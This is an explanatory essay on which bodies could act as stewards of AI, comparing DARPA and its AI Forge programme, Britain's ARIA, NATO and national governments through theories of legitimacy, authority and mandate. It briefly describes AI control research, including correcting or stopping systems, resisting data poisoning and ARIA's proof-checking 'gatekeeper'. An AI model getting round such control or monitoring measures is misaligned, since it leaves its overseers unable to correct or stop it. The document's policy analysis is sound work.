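# Who should hold stewardship over AI and automation: defence research agencies, the United Nations and other candidates

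## What a steward of AI does, and what it needs

Stewardship of artificial intelligence (AI) is a continuing responsibility, held on behalf of others, for how the technology develops and how people use it. A handful of companies now build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, and make most of the decisions about them. Governments fund some of the research and regulate some of the uses. People disagree about who should have a larger role. Candidates include military research funders, the United Nations, a new international agency and various coalitions.

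Some of that disagreement comes from different ideas of what a steward does. People who want the UN in charge may be thinking about who has the right to decide for the world, while those who prefer a defence agency may be thinking about who can get things done. It helps to define the job before comparing the candidates.

### The job and its five functions

A prominent use of "stewardship" in this field is in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of 38 mostly wealthy states. The OECD describes the Recommendation as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its first half sets out principles for "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", on matters such as human rights, safety and accountability. The Recommendation defines "AI system" and several other terms but not "stewardship".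 It addresses the principles to all "stakeholders", meaning everyone whom AI systems involve or affect. On that reading, a hospital patient is a steward of AI alongside the company whose model reads the patient's scans. The OECD expects more of those who build and run the systems, but it does not name a body that should act when action is needed.

A steward is more usefully defined as a particular body with a lasting duty, distinct from an owner, a funder or a regulator. A company that owns a model may sell, alter or delete it for its own benefit, whereas a steward has to justify the same choices by the interests of other people. A funder can influence what researchers attempt, but that influence tends to end with the grant. A regulator is closer to a steward because it acts for the public, but it mostly sets limits on what others do, and a steward would also have to consider which research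 ought to happen.

The work divides into five functions:

1. Steering research, or deciding which problems get money and talent. DARPA, the research funder of the US military, does this for defence.
2. Assessing risks, or finding out what a system can do and what might go wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, in some cases before their release.
3. Setting standards, or turning general aims into specifications that an engineer can meet. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are doing this for the EU's AI Act, where they have to work out what "fairness" or "human oversight" requires of a product.
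4. Verifying compliance, or checking from outside that a state or company is doing what it promised. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count centrifuges and look for traces of nuclear material.
5. Enforcing rules, or making it costly to break them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order the recall of a medical device that uses AI, or withdraw the authorisation to sell it.

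Some of these functions are much harder than others. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six governance arrangements, including the British, European, nuclear and medical ones above, and points out that AI inspectors have nothing comparable to centrifuges to count. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Verification therefore transfers worst from the nuclear case, although it is the function on which proposals for an "IAEA for AI" most depend.

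In *The Concept of International Delegation*, the legal scholars Bradley and Kelley (2008) divide the work further, listing eight kinds of authority that states hand to international bodies, from research and advice to binding legislation. They warn that a claim about one kind may not hold for another. They group monitoring with enforcement because both aim at compliance, but the two are worth separating for AI. The IAEA's board, for example, can find a state in breach, but any punishment depends on the UN Security Council, where five states hold vetoes. In Iran's case, Rost notes, even the board's finding of June 2025 came years after the violations. A proposal that the UN should control AI is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of the five functions the UN would take on.

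### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions for others. In surveys, the word also means the belief that a body has that right, and either can exist without the other. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call the right normative legitimacy and the belief sociological legitimacy. Polls about whom people trust with AI measure only the belief.

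Those who grant a body this right accept that its rules carry weight even when they dislike them. A club member follows the club's rules because they joined, without judging each rule afresh. Likewise, a company treats the steward as legitimate when it delays a model because the steward said so, even though its own engineers think the model is safe.

Buchanan and Keohane consider some simple standards for global institutions and find all of them inadequate. The most familiar is state consent, under which a body is legitimate if states lawfully created it. But many governments abuse their own citizens, and Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of such governments can't make an institution legitimate. Counting only the consent of democracies helps, but a weak democracy may join a body like the World Trade Organization mainly because staying out would do it too much harm, and democratic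 governments also tend to neglect foreigners. A worldwide democracy would address that neglect, but there is no worldwide public to take part in it.

Their own standard keeps the continuing consent of rights-respecting democracies as a strong presumption and adds three criteria:

- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights.
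- Comparative benefit: it provides something people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do significantly better without excessive costs of switching.
- Institutional integrity: its conduct broadly matches its own procedures and declared goals.

The more of these standards an institution meets, the stronger its claim to legitimacy, but one that misses a standard may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough. Buchanan and Keohane cite the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food while under sanctions, as a failure of integrity. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

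Outsiders need information to judge any of this, so Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to justify their main decisions in public and let critics challenge even their basic goals. Accountability alone is not enough, because an institution may be accountable to the wrong people. They observe that the World Bank, for example, was highly accountable to its biggest donors.

The standard needs some adjusting for AI. Buchanan and Keohane designed it for multilateral bodies, and the consent of democratic states means little for a company or for an agency that answers to one government. The three criteria are easier to apply. Under comparative benefit, a candidate's legitimacy depends partly on who else is available, so a mediocre steward may have a decent claim until a better one becomes feasible. Openness is harder to apply, because a steward that learns how a model could help an attacker should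 not publish the details. Buchanan and Keohane allow for this with a strong but rebuttable presumption of transparency, under which whoever keeps a secret must justify keeping it.

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, starts instead from Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people. Government *by* the people has "input" legitimacy, which comes from participation: decisions bind because they express what the governed want. Government *for* the people has "output" legitimacy, which comes from results: decisions bind because they solve problems that people could not solve separately. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003), Scharpf adds that success on one side cannot fully make up for failure on the other. A defence agency with an excellent safety record could therefore still lack input legitimacy, and an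 assembly that heard every country but achieved nothing would lack output legitimacy. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput", the quality of the process between input and output, including its openness to consultation.

How much legitimacy a body needs also depends on what it can do. Scharpf argues that policies that seriously infringe on life, liberty or property need stronger justification than policies that do little harm. Expertise can be enough for a steward that only publishes risk reports, but one that can shut a data centre or withdraw a product that millions of people rely on needs much more legitimacy.

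A steward's decisions also affect people who have no say in them. Scharpf's example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could put French workers out of work although no French voter had any say in German policy. The release of a frontier model raises the same problem on a larger scale, and no amount of participation inside one country removes it. Moving the decision to an international body would not fully solve it either, because majority rule, in Scharpf's account, requires people who share enough of an identity to accept being outvoted by one another, and such a shared identity is scarce across borders.

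In later work, Scharpf relates the two kinds of legitimacy to governments as "agents" and as "trustees" of the people. A steward resembles a trustee, who must look after people's interests even when those people have given no instructions. People may therefore judge stewards by results alone and forget to consult the beneficiaries.

### Authority

Authority is the power to make others comply. Part of it is legal, where a statute or treaty entitles the body to give orders, as with the FDA's power of recall. But legal power can be ineffective if nobody is in place to use it. The EU's AI Act provides for removing unlawful systems from the market, yet Rost reports that 14 of the 27 member states had named no national authority by the deadline.

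The rest is practical power, which for AI comes mainly from money, access to models and control of chips. The World Bank's donors show how well money works without any formal right of command. Access to models matters because nobody can assess a system they cannot examine. As of early 2026, according to Rost, the UK's AI Security Institute could test only what companies agreed to share. It could not compel disclosure or block a release, and a company could stop cooperating at any time. Developers train frontier models on large numbers of specialised chips that few firms can make, so a government that can block sales of those chips can slow down a foreign developer beyond the reach of its courts.

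Companies start with an advantage because they can already change, withhold or switch off their own models, while almost every other candidate would first need a law, a treaty or an invitation.

### Mandate

A mandate is the task that a body's creators have given it, together with the limits they set. Political scientists study this as delegation. In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues describe a "principal" who grants an "agent" conditional authority to act in the principal's place. A principal must be able both to grant the authority and to take it back. The US Congress is the president's principal when it lets the president write environmental rules and keeps the power to withdraw that permission. Its power to impeach the president is not enough on its own. Donors and lobbyists may put heavy pressure on an agency without being its principals in this sense.

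An international body receives its authority through a chain of grants. Bradley and Kelley trace this chain from citizens to a legislature, then to an executive, and then from several executives together to the body itself, whose officials may pass work to contractors. A body that exceeds its grant acts *ultra vires*, outside its powers. Each added link puts more distance between the voter and the decision.

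How easily the principals can take back a mandate matters a great deal in practice. A national parliament can usually end a regulator's independence with an ordinary law, as Scharpf notes. The European Central Bank's task of keeping prices stable is set by a treaty, and every member state must ratify any change to it. Britain's institute is at the opposite extreme, because a minister created it without legislation. Rost counts two changes to its mandate in its first 15 months, which moved it from AI safety broadly towards national security and left bias and discrimination out of its scope. A mandate that is easy to change can be corrected, but it can also be redirected, and it isn't obvious whether that is a worse danger for AI than a mandate that is hard to correct.

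Bodies can also drift when nobody has changed their instructions. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to "slack", in which an agent makes too little effort (shirking) or bends policy towards its own preferences (slippage). The principals that delegated to it can respond with detailed rules or close supervision. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose their own sites and methods, but had little real independence because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for particular results. An AI steward would probably need similar freedom to choose its methods, since no treaty drafter can specify tests for models that don't exist yet. Its principals would then have to control it mostly through supervision.

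Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, offer an explanation that does not depend on selfish officials. Bureaucracies draw power from general rules and expertise, which they use to decide, for instance, what makes someone a "refugee". Devotion to these rules can lead staff to put procedure ahead of the mission. An AI testing body could, in the same way, keep running its approved tests long after models have become too advanced for them. Barnett and Finnemore also doubt that states will close an organisation that performs badly, since many survive repeated poor results.

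A body can do well on one of the three tests and badly on another, as the OECD does. Its governing council has instructed a committee to measure AI, write practical guidance and report back at set intervals, which is a clear mandate from known principals. But OECD Recommendations are not legally binding. The organisation chose this weaker form even though it can also adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain.

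### Automation, and the candidates

Automation means machines taking over human work, with or without advanced AI. The OECD reserves the term "AI system" for machines that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A welding arm that repeats a fixed path falls outside this definition because it infers nothing, but it still replaces a welder. A steward of automation would therefore be responsible for older machinery too, and for a different kind of harm, since people can lose work or pay even when every system works as intended. The OECD asks governments to ease the change with training, social protection and talks that include workers. Those are jobs for labour ministries and welfare offices, and a team that excels at testing models for cyberattack skills may be unable to help people who lose their jobs.

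The candidates for some or all of this work are:

- Defence research agencies, such as DARPA, which fund research for military purposes.
- National governments, including their defence ministries, armed forces and intelligence services.
- The United Nations, with its main organs and the specialised agencies linked to it.
- A new international agency, which states would set up for AI by treaty.
- The companies that develop frontier AI, acting singly or under shared commitments.
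- Coalitions of states that agree on rules among themselves without waiting for the rest.
- Multistakeholder bodies, where companies, experts and civil society decide with governments or without them.
- A regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions with none in overall charge.

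## Defence research agencies as stewards

DARPA is the best-known defence research agency, and other governments have copied it. It has funded AI research since the 1960s, and in 2026 it began a programme with leading AI companies on how to understand and control their models. This makes it a real example for people who want a technically capable steward. Its methods are unusually well suited to steering research but much less suited to the rest of a steward's work.

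### How DARPA works

Neil McElroy, the US defence secretary, set up DARPA in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The agency's purpose is to give the United States new military technologies first and to prevent rivals from surprising it with theirs. It belongs to the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and its director reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. According to DARPA, Congress gave it $4.322 billion for 2026, and the president requested $5.039 billion for 2027.

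Few people decide how to spend this money. DARPA (2024) reported about 250 government employees, including nearly 100 programme managers who oversaw some 300 projects. The agency has no laboratories of its own and pays others to do the research. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) reports that industry did 62 percent of that research in 2020 and universities did 18 percent.

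A DARPA programme often starts with one of the agency's managers. They come from universities, companies or start-ups, usually for three to five years, and about a quarter of them leave each year. A manager needs the agreement of an office head and the director to start a programme, and then sets milestones, chooses the teams and follows their progress. Managers may ask outside scientists to review proposals but don't have to. Their counterparts at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large civilian funder of basic research, must convene review panels and mostly follow the panels' rankings. If a DARPA project misses its milestones, the manager can end it quickly and move the money elsewhere. DARPA generally funds an idea just long enough to find out whether it is feasible, and leaves the armed forces or companies to turn a prototype into a working product.

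Congress gives DARPA a lot of freedom. The agency can hire experts outside the normal civil-service procedures and sign agreements that bypass the government's procurement regulations, which helps to attract companies that would never bid for an ordinary defence contract. In 2015 Congress also dropped a requirement that DARPA send it a strategic plan every two years. This freedom has produced some strange research. In the 1970s the agency studied telepathy as a way of spying, and it once supported a "mechanical elephant" for the jungles of Vietnam until a director called it a "damn fool" project and stopped it. The Congressional Research Service reports worries that managers leave so soon that the agency loses track of what it has already tried, and that they recruit their successors from the same networks.

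### Its record in AI

In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing programme, which aimed to produce machine intelligence within about a decade. The programme had cost about $1 billion by the time it ended in 1993, according to Roland and Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA funded chips, computer designs and AI software together and tied them to three military projects: a driverless vehicle for the Army, a computer assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. The programme helped to advance parallel computing but did not produce machine intelligence. DARPA's research on automated planning produced practical results sooner. In 1991 the US military used a scheduling program called DART to move vehicles, cargo and people for the Gulf War, and DARPA later said that DART alone had repaid its 30 years of spending on AI.

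The agency then tried prizes. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to finish a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert. The best entry, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after just over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held the race again in October 2005. Five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won the $2 million. Carnegie Mellon won a third contest in 2007, which offered $3.5 million in prizes and took place on mock city streets with other traffic. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, later led Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo.

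Some later programmes came closer to what people now call AI safety. Explainable AI, which ran from 2017 to 2021, funded methods for showing users why a system reached a decision. In 2018 DARPA promised more than $2 billion over several years for AI Next, a wider campaign whose aims included more robust and explainable systems. A more recent programme, CLARA, combines machine learning with automated logical reasoning so that engineers can check a system's conclusions by proof (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*).

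In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, teams competed to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software, the freely shared code on which hospitals, water systems and much else depend. DARPA set aside $29.5 million for prizes, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI provided access to their models. In the final, in August 2025, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, and also found 18 real flaws. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the top prize of $4 million.

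Everyone could see whether a contest had been won, because a car had crossed the finish line or a program no longer had its flaw. Much of AI safety has no such criterion, since no test can prove that a model is safe. DARPA's success with prizes is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for how it would do with AI safety, where part of the work is to find out what should count as success.

### AI Forge

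AI Forge began with one sentence in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan called for a programme to advance research on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. DARPA was to lead the programme, working with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models and helps develop standards for them.

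In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on a list of problems, which DARPA published on 1 June as 15 research challenges, five in each of three fields. DARPA plans to update its *AI Forge* report, which sets out the challenges, every six months as the technology changes.

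Interpretability means finding out why a system behaved as it did. The report calls for methods that work on large models and on agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Control means making sure a system does what its operators intend, and correcting or stopping it when it doesn't. Adversarial robustness means keeping a system reliable when someone tries to trick it or corrupt its training data.

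According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announcement, the government is involved because many of these problems have no immediate commercial use, so companies give them less attention. Universities have people who would like to work on them but rarely have enough computing power or access to the best models. Marge (2026), the DARPA manager who runs the programme, states flatly in the slides *Frontier AI for National Security* that the market will not solve the problem by itself.

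In Marge's slides, DARPA leads a governing council, with the NSF as co-leader. The council provides the basic funding and approves projects. The companies advise on the science and supply computing power and credits for using their models. In return they get intellectual property, early software releases, contact with promising researchers and, through DARPA, clearances for secure facilities. A separate national security advisory board contributes problems and realistic data. University teams do the research, and a non-profit, Riverside Research, handles the administration.

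Nearly 130 universities and other institutions responded to DARPA's request for information in June. The request described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. The first call for proposals was narrower, capping each project at $1.5 million for labour and overheads, not including computing. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the forum's public website, run by a contractor, gives the rules. Each university could submit one proposal. The governing council picks teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day", then chooses the winners, who have 12 months to produce results. Teams should release their work under permissive open-source licences, which let almost anyone use and alter it. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and all non-citizens taking part, including permanent residents, need approval before the pitch stage.

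By late August, the GovSignals site showed the first call as closed and listed 129 participating institutions, 13 government sponsors and no active projects. In October the Pentagon signed an agreement with the NSF to coordinate research. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE's Genesis Mission* reports that the agreement covers AI Forge, which the Pentagon values at $40 million. Later that month, DARPA's *AI Forge* page still described the forum as something the programme would establish. DARPA does not appear to have named any winning teams.

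Forty million dollars would fund about 26 projects at the first round's cap, if all of it went to projects. It is less than 1 percent of DARPA's 2026 budget. AI Forge is good evidence that a defence agency can get competing companies to agree on a list of safety problems, but it has no research results to judge yet.

### The case for a defence agency

Much of the case rests on DARPA's staff. Choosing between rival approaches to interpretability takes someone who knows the field well enough to disagree with its leading figures. DARPA can hire such a person from a university or a company, give them a budget and let them act on their own judgement. A ministry that relied on career officials and committees would find this harder and would move more slowly, which matters in a field where new models appear every few months.

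DARPA is also unusually willing to fund research that may fail. It does not try to put every project into use, because a perfect record would suggest that it was taking too few risks. That attitude suits AI safety, where some of the most ambitious ideas may prove impossible. For example, nobody knows whether people will be able to read a very capable model's reasoning from its internal workings. An ordinary funder might reasonably hesitate to spend millions on the question, but a steward would want to know the answer either way.

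Another argument for defence research agencies is that companies will tend to spend too little on work such as tracing an AI agent's mistakes, because a company that invents a better method bears the whole cost while its competitors and the public share the benefit. However, frontier developers employ their own interpretability and control researchers and publish some of what they find, so DARPA is adding to a field that companies already fund. The funding gap is probably larger for problems that matter mainly to governments, such as how to stop an agent from carrying secrets between systems with different levels of classification.

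Access may be the hardest of DARPA's advantages to copy. DARPA brought eight competing companies into a room with the intelligence agencies, and it can arrange security clearances. A steward that assesses risks has to know how hostile states attack AI systems and how its own government uses them, and much of that information is secret. A university consortium or a UN committee would have trouble getting it.

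### One country's advantage

DARPA's mandate is to give the US military an advantage, and any benefit to other people comes second. DARPA is open about this in the AI Forge report, which gives American dominance in AI as part of the aim. The mandate also affects which questions researchers get to ask. One challenge concerns systems that keep learning after deployment, which an enemy could corrupt by feeding them bad data. The report takes the position that the benefits of these systems in the field outweigh the risks and calls on researchers to make them more secure, whereas a neutral steward might begin by asking whether armies should use them at all. Two of the challenges on control also call for safeguards that do not get in the way of the mission.

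Control research produces tools that make an AI system do what its operator intends. These tools protect the operator, but they protect other people only if the operator means those people well. An army does not mean its enemies well, so a perfectly controllable weapon could be safe by AI Forge's definition and still endanger people in other countries. Those people have no vote in the United States, just as Scharpf's French workers had no vote on German interest rates.

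Supporters can answer that useful results usually spread to civilian use. The internet grew partly out of a network that DARPA funded, and the agency helped shrink satellite-navigation receivers enough to fit into consumer devices. With permissive licences, a hospital in Kenya or a laboratory in Shanghai could use an AI Forge method for detecting corrupted data. The military also has strong reasons to want AI that fails less often, and many of the failures it worries about would hurt civilians too.

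This is a good answer about the results of the research, which are useful whoever paid for them, but a weaker one about priorities. The US government and a few companies chose the 15 challenges, which do not include discrimination by hiring software or the loss of jobs to automation. A president could try to broaden DARPA's mandate, but the precedent is discouraging. In 1993 the Clinton administration dropped "Defense" from the agency's name and pushed it towards technologies with both civilian and military uses. Congress ordered the word restored in 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service.

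### Money without authority

DARPA cannot inspect a company's model, delay its release or take it off the market. Its influence comes from agreements that a company is free to refuse. AI Forge also depends partly on the companies, because its university teams need their models and computing credits to do the research. The companies helped choose the problems, which makes sense for a research programme because they know their own systems best. But an agency that relies on companies' cooperation is in a poor position to discipline them. The $40 million would also not buy much influence over firms that spend billions on computing.

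A steward's duty is also meant to last, but DARPA's projects end by design and its managers leave after a few years. Once a prototype works, somebody else decides how to use it, and DARPA has no general duty to watch what happens next. This turnover keeps its research fresh, but it would be a serious weakness in a body that had to monitor the same companies for decades.

These jobs could be divided, with DARPA steering research while other bodies assess risks and enforce rules. One advantage is that researchers may be more candid about failures with a funder that has no power to punish anyone. AI Forge already includes CAISI, which could turn the results into tests and standards, and the armed forces, which could refuse to buy systems that fail those tests. Because the armed forces are a large customer, this would give them practical authority, but only over companies that want their business.

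That reply succeeds by narrowing DARPA's role to that of a contributor to stewardship, responsible for one of the five functions and helpful with two more. It leaves open who the steward would be.

### How outsiders read military research

Military sponsorship can change what other people think a piece of research is for, whatever the researchers intend. The clearest examples come from biology.

In 2016 DARPA announced Insect Allies, a programme to use insects such as aphids to carry engineered viruses to crops. The viruses would change the plants' genes within a single growing season, so that a crop already in the ground could survive a drought, a disease or a deliberate attack. In the *Science* article *Agricultural Research, or a New Bioweapon System?*, Reeves and colleagues (2018) asked why the programme needed insects. Farmers could spray a treatment on their own fields, whereas released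 insects are hard to control and would suit someone who wanted to reach another country's fields. Reeves and colleagues saw little realistic benefit for agriculture and warned that other states might conclude that the United States was developing a weapon.

The programme's appearance also mattered legally. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological agents that have no peaceful justification, along with the means of delivering them for hostile purposes, so the same virus and insect can be lawful or unlawful depending on what they are for. DARPA rejected the criticism, saying that the work aimed to protect the food supply and took place under containment, and that the teams had to build in ways of stopping the insects from spreading. These were reasonable answers about safety, but they could do little to reduce suspicion, because a foreign government cannot easily check a military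 agency's intentions.

A dispute over gene drives in 2017 is even closer to the case of AI. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population. It might one day eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria, but it might also damage ecosystems. In July 2017 DARPA announced $65 million for Safe Genes, a programme largely about limiting, reversing or blocking gene editing, including gene drives. In December campaigners against gene drives published emails they had obtained through freedom-of-information requests, and described DARPA as the largest funder of gene-drive research. *The Guardian* reported a total of about $100 million.

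The emails also showed that a public-relations firm had organised scientists to join an online discussion under the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity, where some groups wanted a moratorium on gene drives. The Gates Foundation, not DARPA, had paid the firm. But the two stories came out together, as a UN expert group was meeting in Montreal, and the campaigners presented both as signs that powerful funders were shaping the debate. Like AI Forge, Safe Genes was mostly safety research that few others would fund, but this did not protect it from criticism. Its defenders could fairly say that without DARPA's money there would have been less work on how to stop a gene drive that went wrong.

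The third case began in the United States after the attacks of September 2001, when DARPA started Total Information Awareness, a programme to search very large collections of data for signs of terrorist plans. John Poindexter, Ronald Reagan's former national security adviser, ran it. Some members of Congress and the American Civil Liberties Union objected that it would invade Americans' privacy. In early 2003 Congress restricted the programme's funds, and DARPA renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness. Poindexter resigned that August, after senators denounced another of his office's projects, a market in which traders could have bet on events such as assassinations. Congress ended the programme's funding in September.

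Supporters of DARPA can take some comfort from this. Elected politicians learned of a dangerous programme, debated it in public and stopped it within about two years, which is more than anyone outside a frontier company can do about a model under development. But Congress ended only the part that the public knew about. The law allowed some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence, and Harris (2006) reported in the *National Journal* article *TIA Lives On* that parts of the programme had moved to the National Security Agency.

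AI Forge has taken some precautions that the earlier programmes lacked or took too late. Its list of challenges is public, the research is unclassified and much of the software should be open. This openness will help most with results that others can test. A Chinese laboratory can check whether a published interpretability tool works, but it can't see how the American intelligence agencies that helped choose the problems will use the answers, and it would have good reason to be wary if the United States proposed using DARPA's tools to check compliance with a treaty.

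### ARIA, China and NATO

Britain has tried DARPA's methods in a civilian agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). An Act of Parliament created ARIA in 2022, and it started work in January 2023 with £800 million for its first few years. It answers to the science ministry. Like DARPA, it has no laboratories and gives temporary programme directors wide freedom, and the Act expressly allows it to back research with a high risk of failure. Ministers cannot use the Act to dissolve it for its first ten years, so it is more secure than Britain's AI Security Institute, which a minister created without legislation.

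ARIA put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, more than the Pentagon's figure for AI Forge. David Dalrymple, who designed Safeguarded AI, wanted AI systems to come with mathematical guarantees of the kind engineers expect for a bridge. In this approach, people first write a mathematical model of the setting where the AI will work, such as an electricity grid, and state what must not happen there. An AI system then proposes a course of action, with a proof that it will stay within those limits or that the chance of breaking them is acceptably small. A simpler program, the "gatekeeper", checks the proof and blocks anything that fails.

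The guarantee depends on how accurately the underlying model represents the world. A proof that an AI will not overload a power line does not help if the model leaves out the storm that brings the line down. The idea is close to DARPA's CLARA, which also relies on machine-checkable proofs. The civilian and military agencies are looking for similar tools and differ mainly in who they expect to use them.

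A civilian agency such as Britain's ARIA gives foreign governments less reason to suspect that it is developing weapons. But being civilian gives it no power over AI companies, and it still serves one country, since ARIA's founding Act requires it to consider benefits to the United Kingdom. ARIA is also less open than DARPA in one respect. Journalists have a legal right to request documents from DARPA under the American Freedom of Information Act, but Parliament exempted ARIA from the British equivalent.

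China's nearest counterparts to DARPA belong to the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces. The commission set up a Science and Technology Commission in 2016, and in 2017 Chinese media reported the creation of a Scientific Research Steering Committee, which they compared with DARPA. Neither body publishes budgets and project lists as DARPA does, so outsiders can't tell how much of their AI research, if any, concerns safety.

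NATO's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) is more open than the Chinese bodies and much smaller than DARPA. It helps start-ups whose products have both civilian and military uses, with first grants of about €100,000 and access to test centres in member countries. A separate NATO Innovation Fund invests €1 billion from 24 allies in young companies. NATO also created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022 to help its members apply the alliance's principles for responsible military AI. A research agency under NATO would answer to 32 governments instead of one, which would give many more people some say in its priorities, but China and Russia would have little more reason to trust it than to trust DARPA.

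## National governments and their security agencies

Unlike DARPA, a national government can force AI companies to comply. It can pass laws, license products, block exports and prosecute people who break the law. Every developer has staff or data centres under the jurisdiction of some country's courts. Only the companies themselves start with more practical control over frontier models, and a legislature can take some of that control away.

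This makes governments an obvious candidate, and the United States has argued at the UN that AI rules should come from them rather than a global body. It has been much less clear about which part of a government should be responsible. A legislature, a civilian regulator and an intelligence service all belong to the state, but they have different mandates, and people have different reasons to trust them.

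### The sovereignty argument

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented the American position to the Security Council in September 2025. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that he rejected any international bid for "centralized control and global governance of AI". According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he instead favoured free citizens, prudent statesmen and independent nations.

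A year later he told the Council that each government should write the rules for its own people. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying, "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf." He did not object to countries talking to each other, but Anews quotes him warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance".

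In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argues that AI governance "must be local" because people in different countries need different things from AI. He says that policies focused on speculative risks protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy, and that central control, even in the name of safety, makes it easier for someone to use AI for tyranny. He warns against repeating the history of nuclear power, which he thinks the world left largely unused for decades when it could have brought abundance. In the United States, he would rather update the existing rules for each industry than regulate AI as a whole.

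The appeal to elected representatives is the strongest part of this argument. Scharpf's point about majority rule supports it, since people accept being outvoted more readily by fellow citizens than by strangers. American voters can also remove a Congress that regulates AI badly, whereas voters have no power to remove the head of a UN agency.

But Kratsios applied the argument to more countries than it covers. Frontier models come mostly from the United States and China, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out. Letting each country decide for itself gives the Chinese Communist Party the same freedom as Congress, even though elections were supposed to justify that freedom.

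It also leaves most other countries little to decide. Kratsios said in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. Their legislatures can regulate how hospitals or banks use a model, but they have much less say over what its developer trains it to do. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that these countries must govern models from companies they cannot license or tax.

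Kratsios answers that governments can buy American technology and own it. He says US companies will build the data centres, local firms can adapt the models to local languages, and sensitive data can stay inside the country. He concedes that no country can realistically make everything itself. Buying American technology would be a real improvement for a government that now has almost no computing power. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council that Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but only 1 percent of its capacity to store and process data. However, a country that owns American chips still needs replacements, and Washington can block their export, which leaves the country's sovereignty fairly dependent on the United States.

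Some harms from AI also cross borders, and an American law, however popular, cannot stop a careless laboratory in another country. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* asks how national control would protect Americans from a pandemic engineered abroad with AI's help, or from a war that began because one country feared losing the race to superintelligence.

Governments are free to cooperate on such dangers, as Kratsios could reply, and a treaty is also an act of sovereign states. If Congress voted to let foreign inspectors into American data centres in return for access to Chinese ones, it would be legislating on the American people's behalf. The sovereignty argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. It is a good reason not to impose a global regulator on countries that reject it, but it does not show that they would be wrong to agree to one.

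### The Super Intelligence Force

The main American initiative since Kratsios's 2026 speech has come from the president, although Kratsios spoke of legislators. On 4 October 2026 Donald Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, which he had just ordered agencies to call "super intelligence". Its leader is Jay Clayton, who has been in charge of the intelligence agencies since August as director of national intelligence. He earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

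Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leading members of the force: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates competition and consumer protection; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the agency that manages the federal workforce. Michael is also an under secretary, and DARPA's director reports to him. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Vice President JD Vance and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, while Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, take part from outside.

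The force has 120 days to report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027. Its subjects include threats to banks, power grids, farming and the water supply, as well as civil liberties and the possible drawbacks of too much regulation. The force may also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about hacks, security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards.

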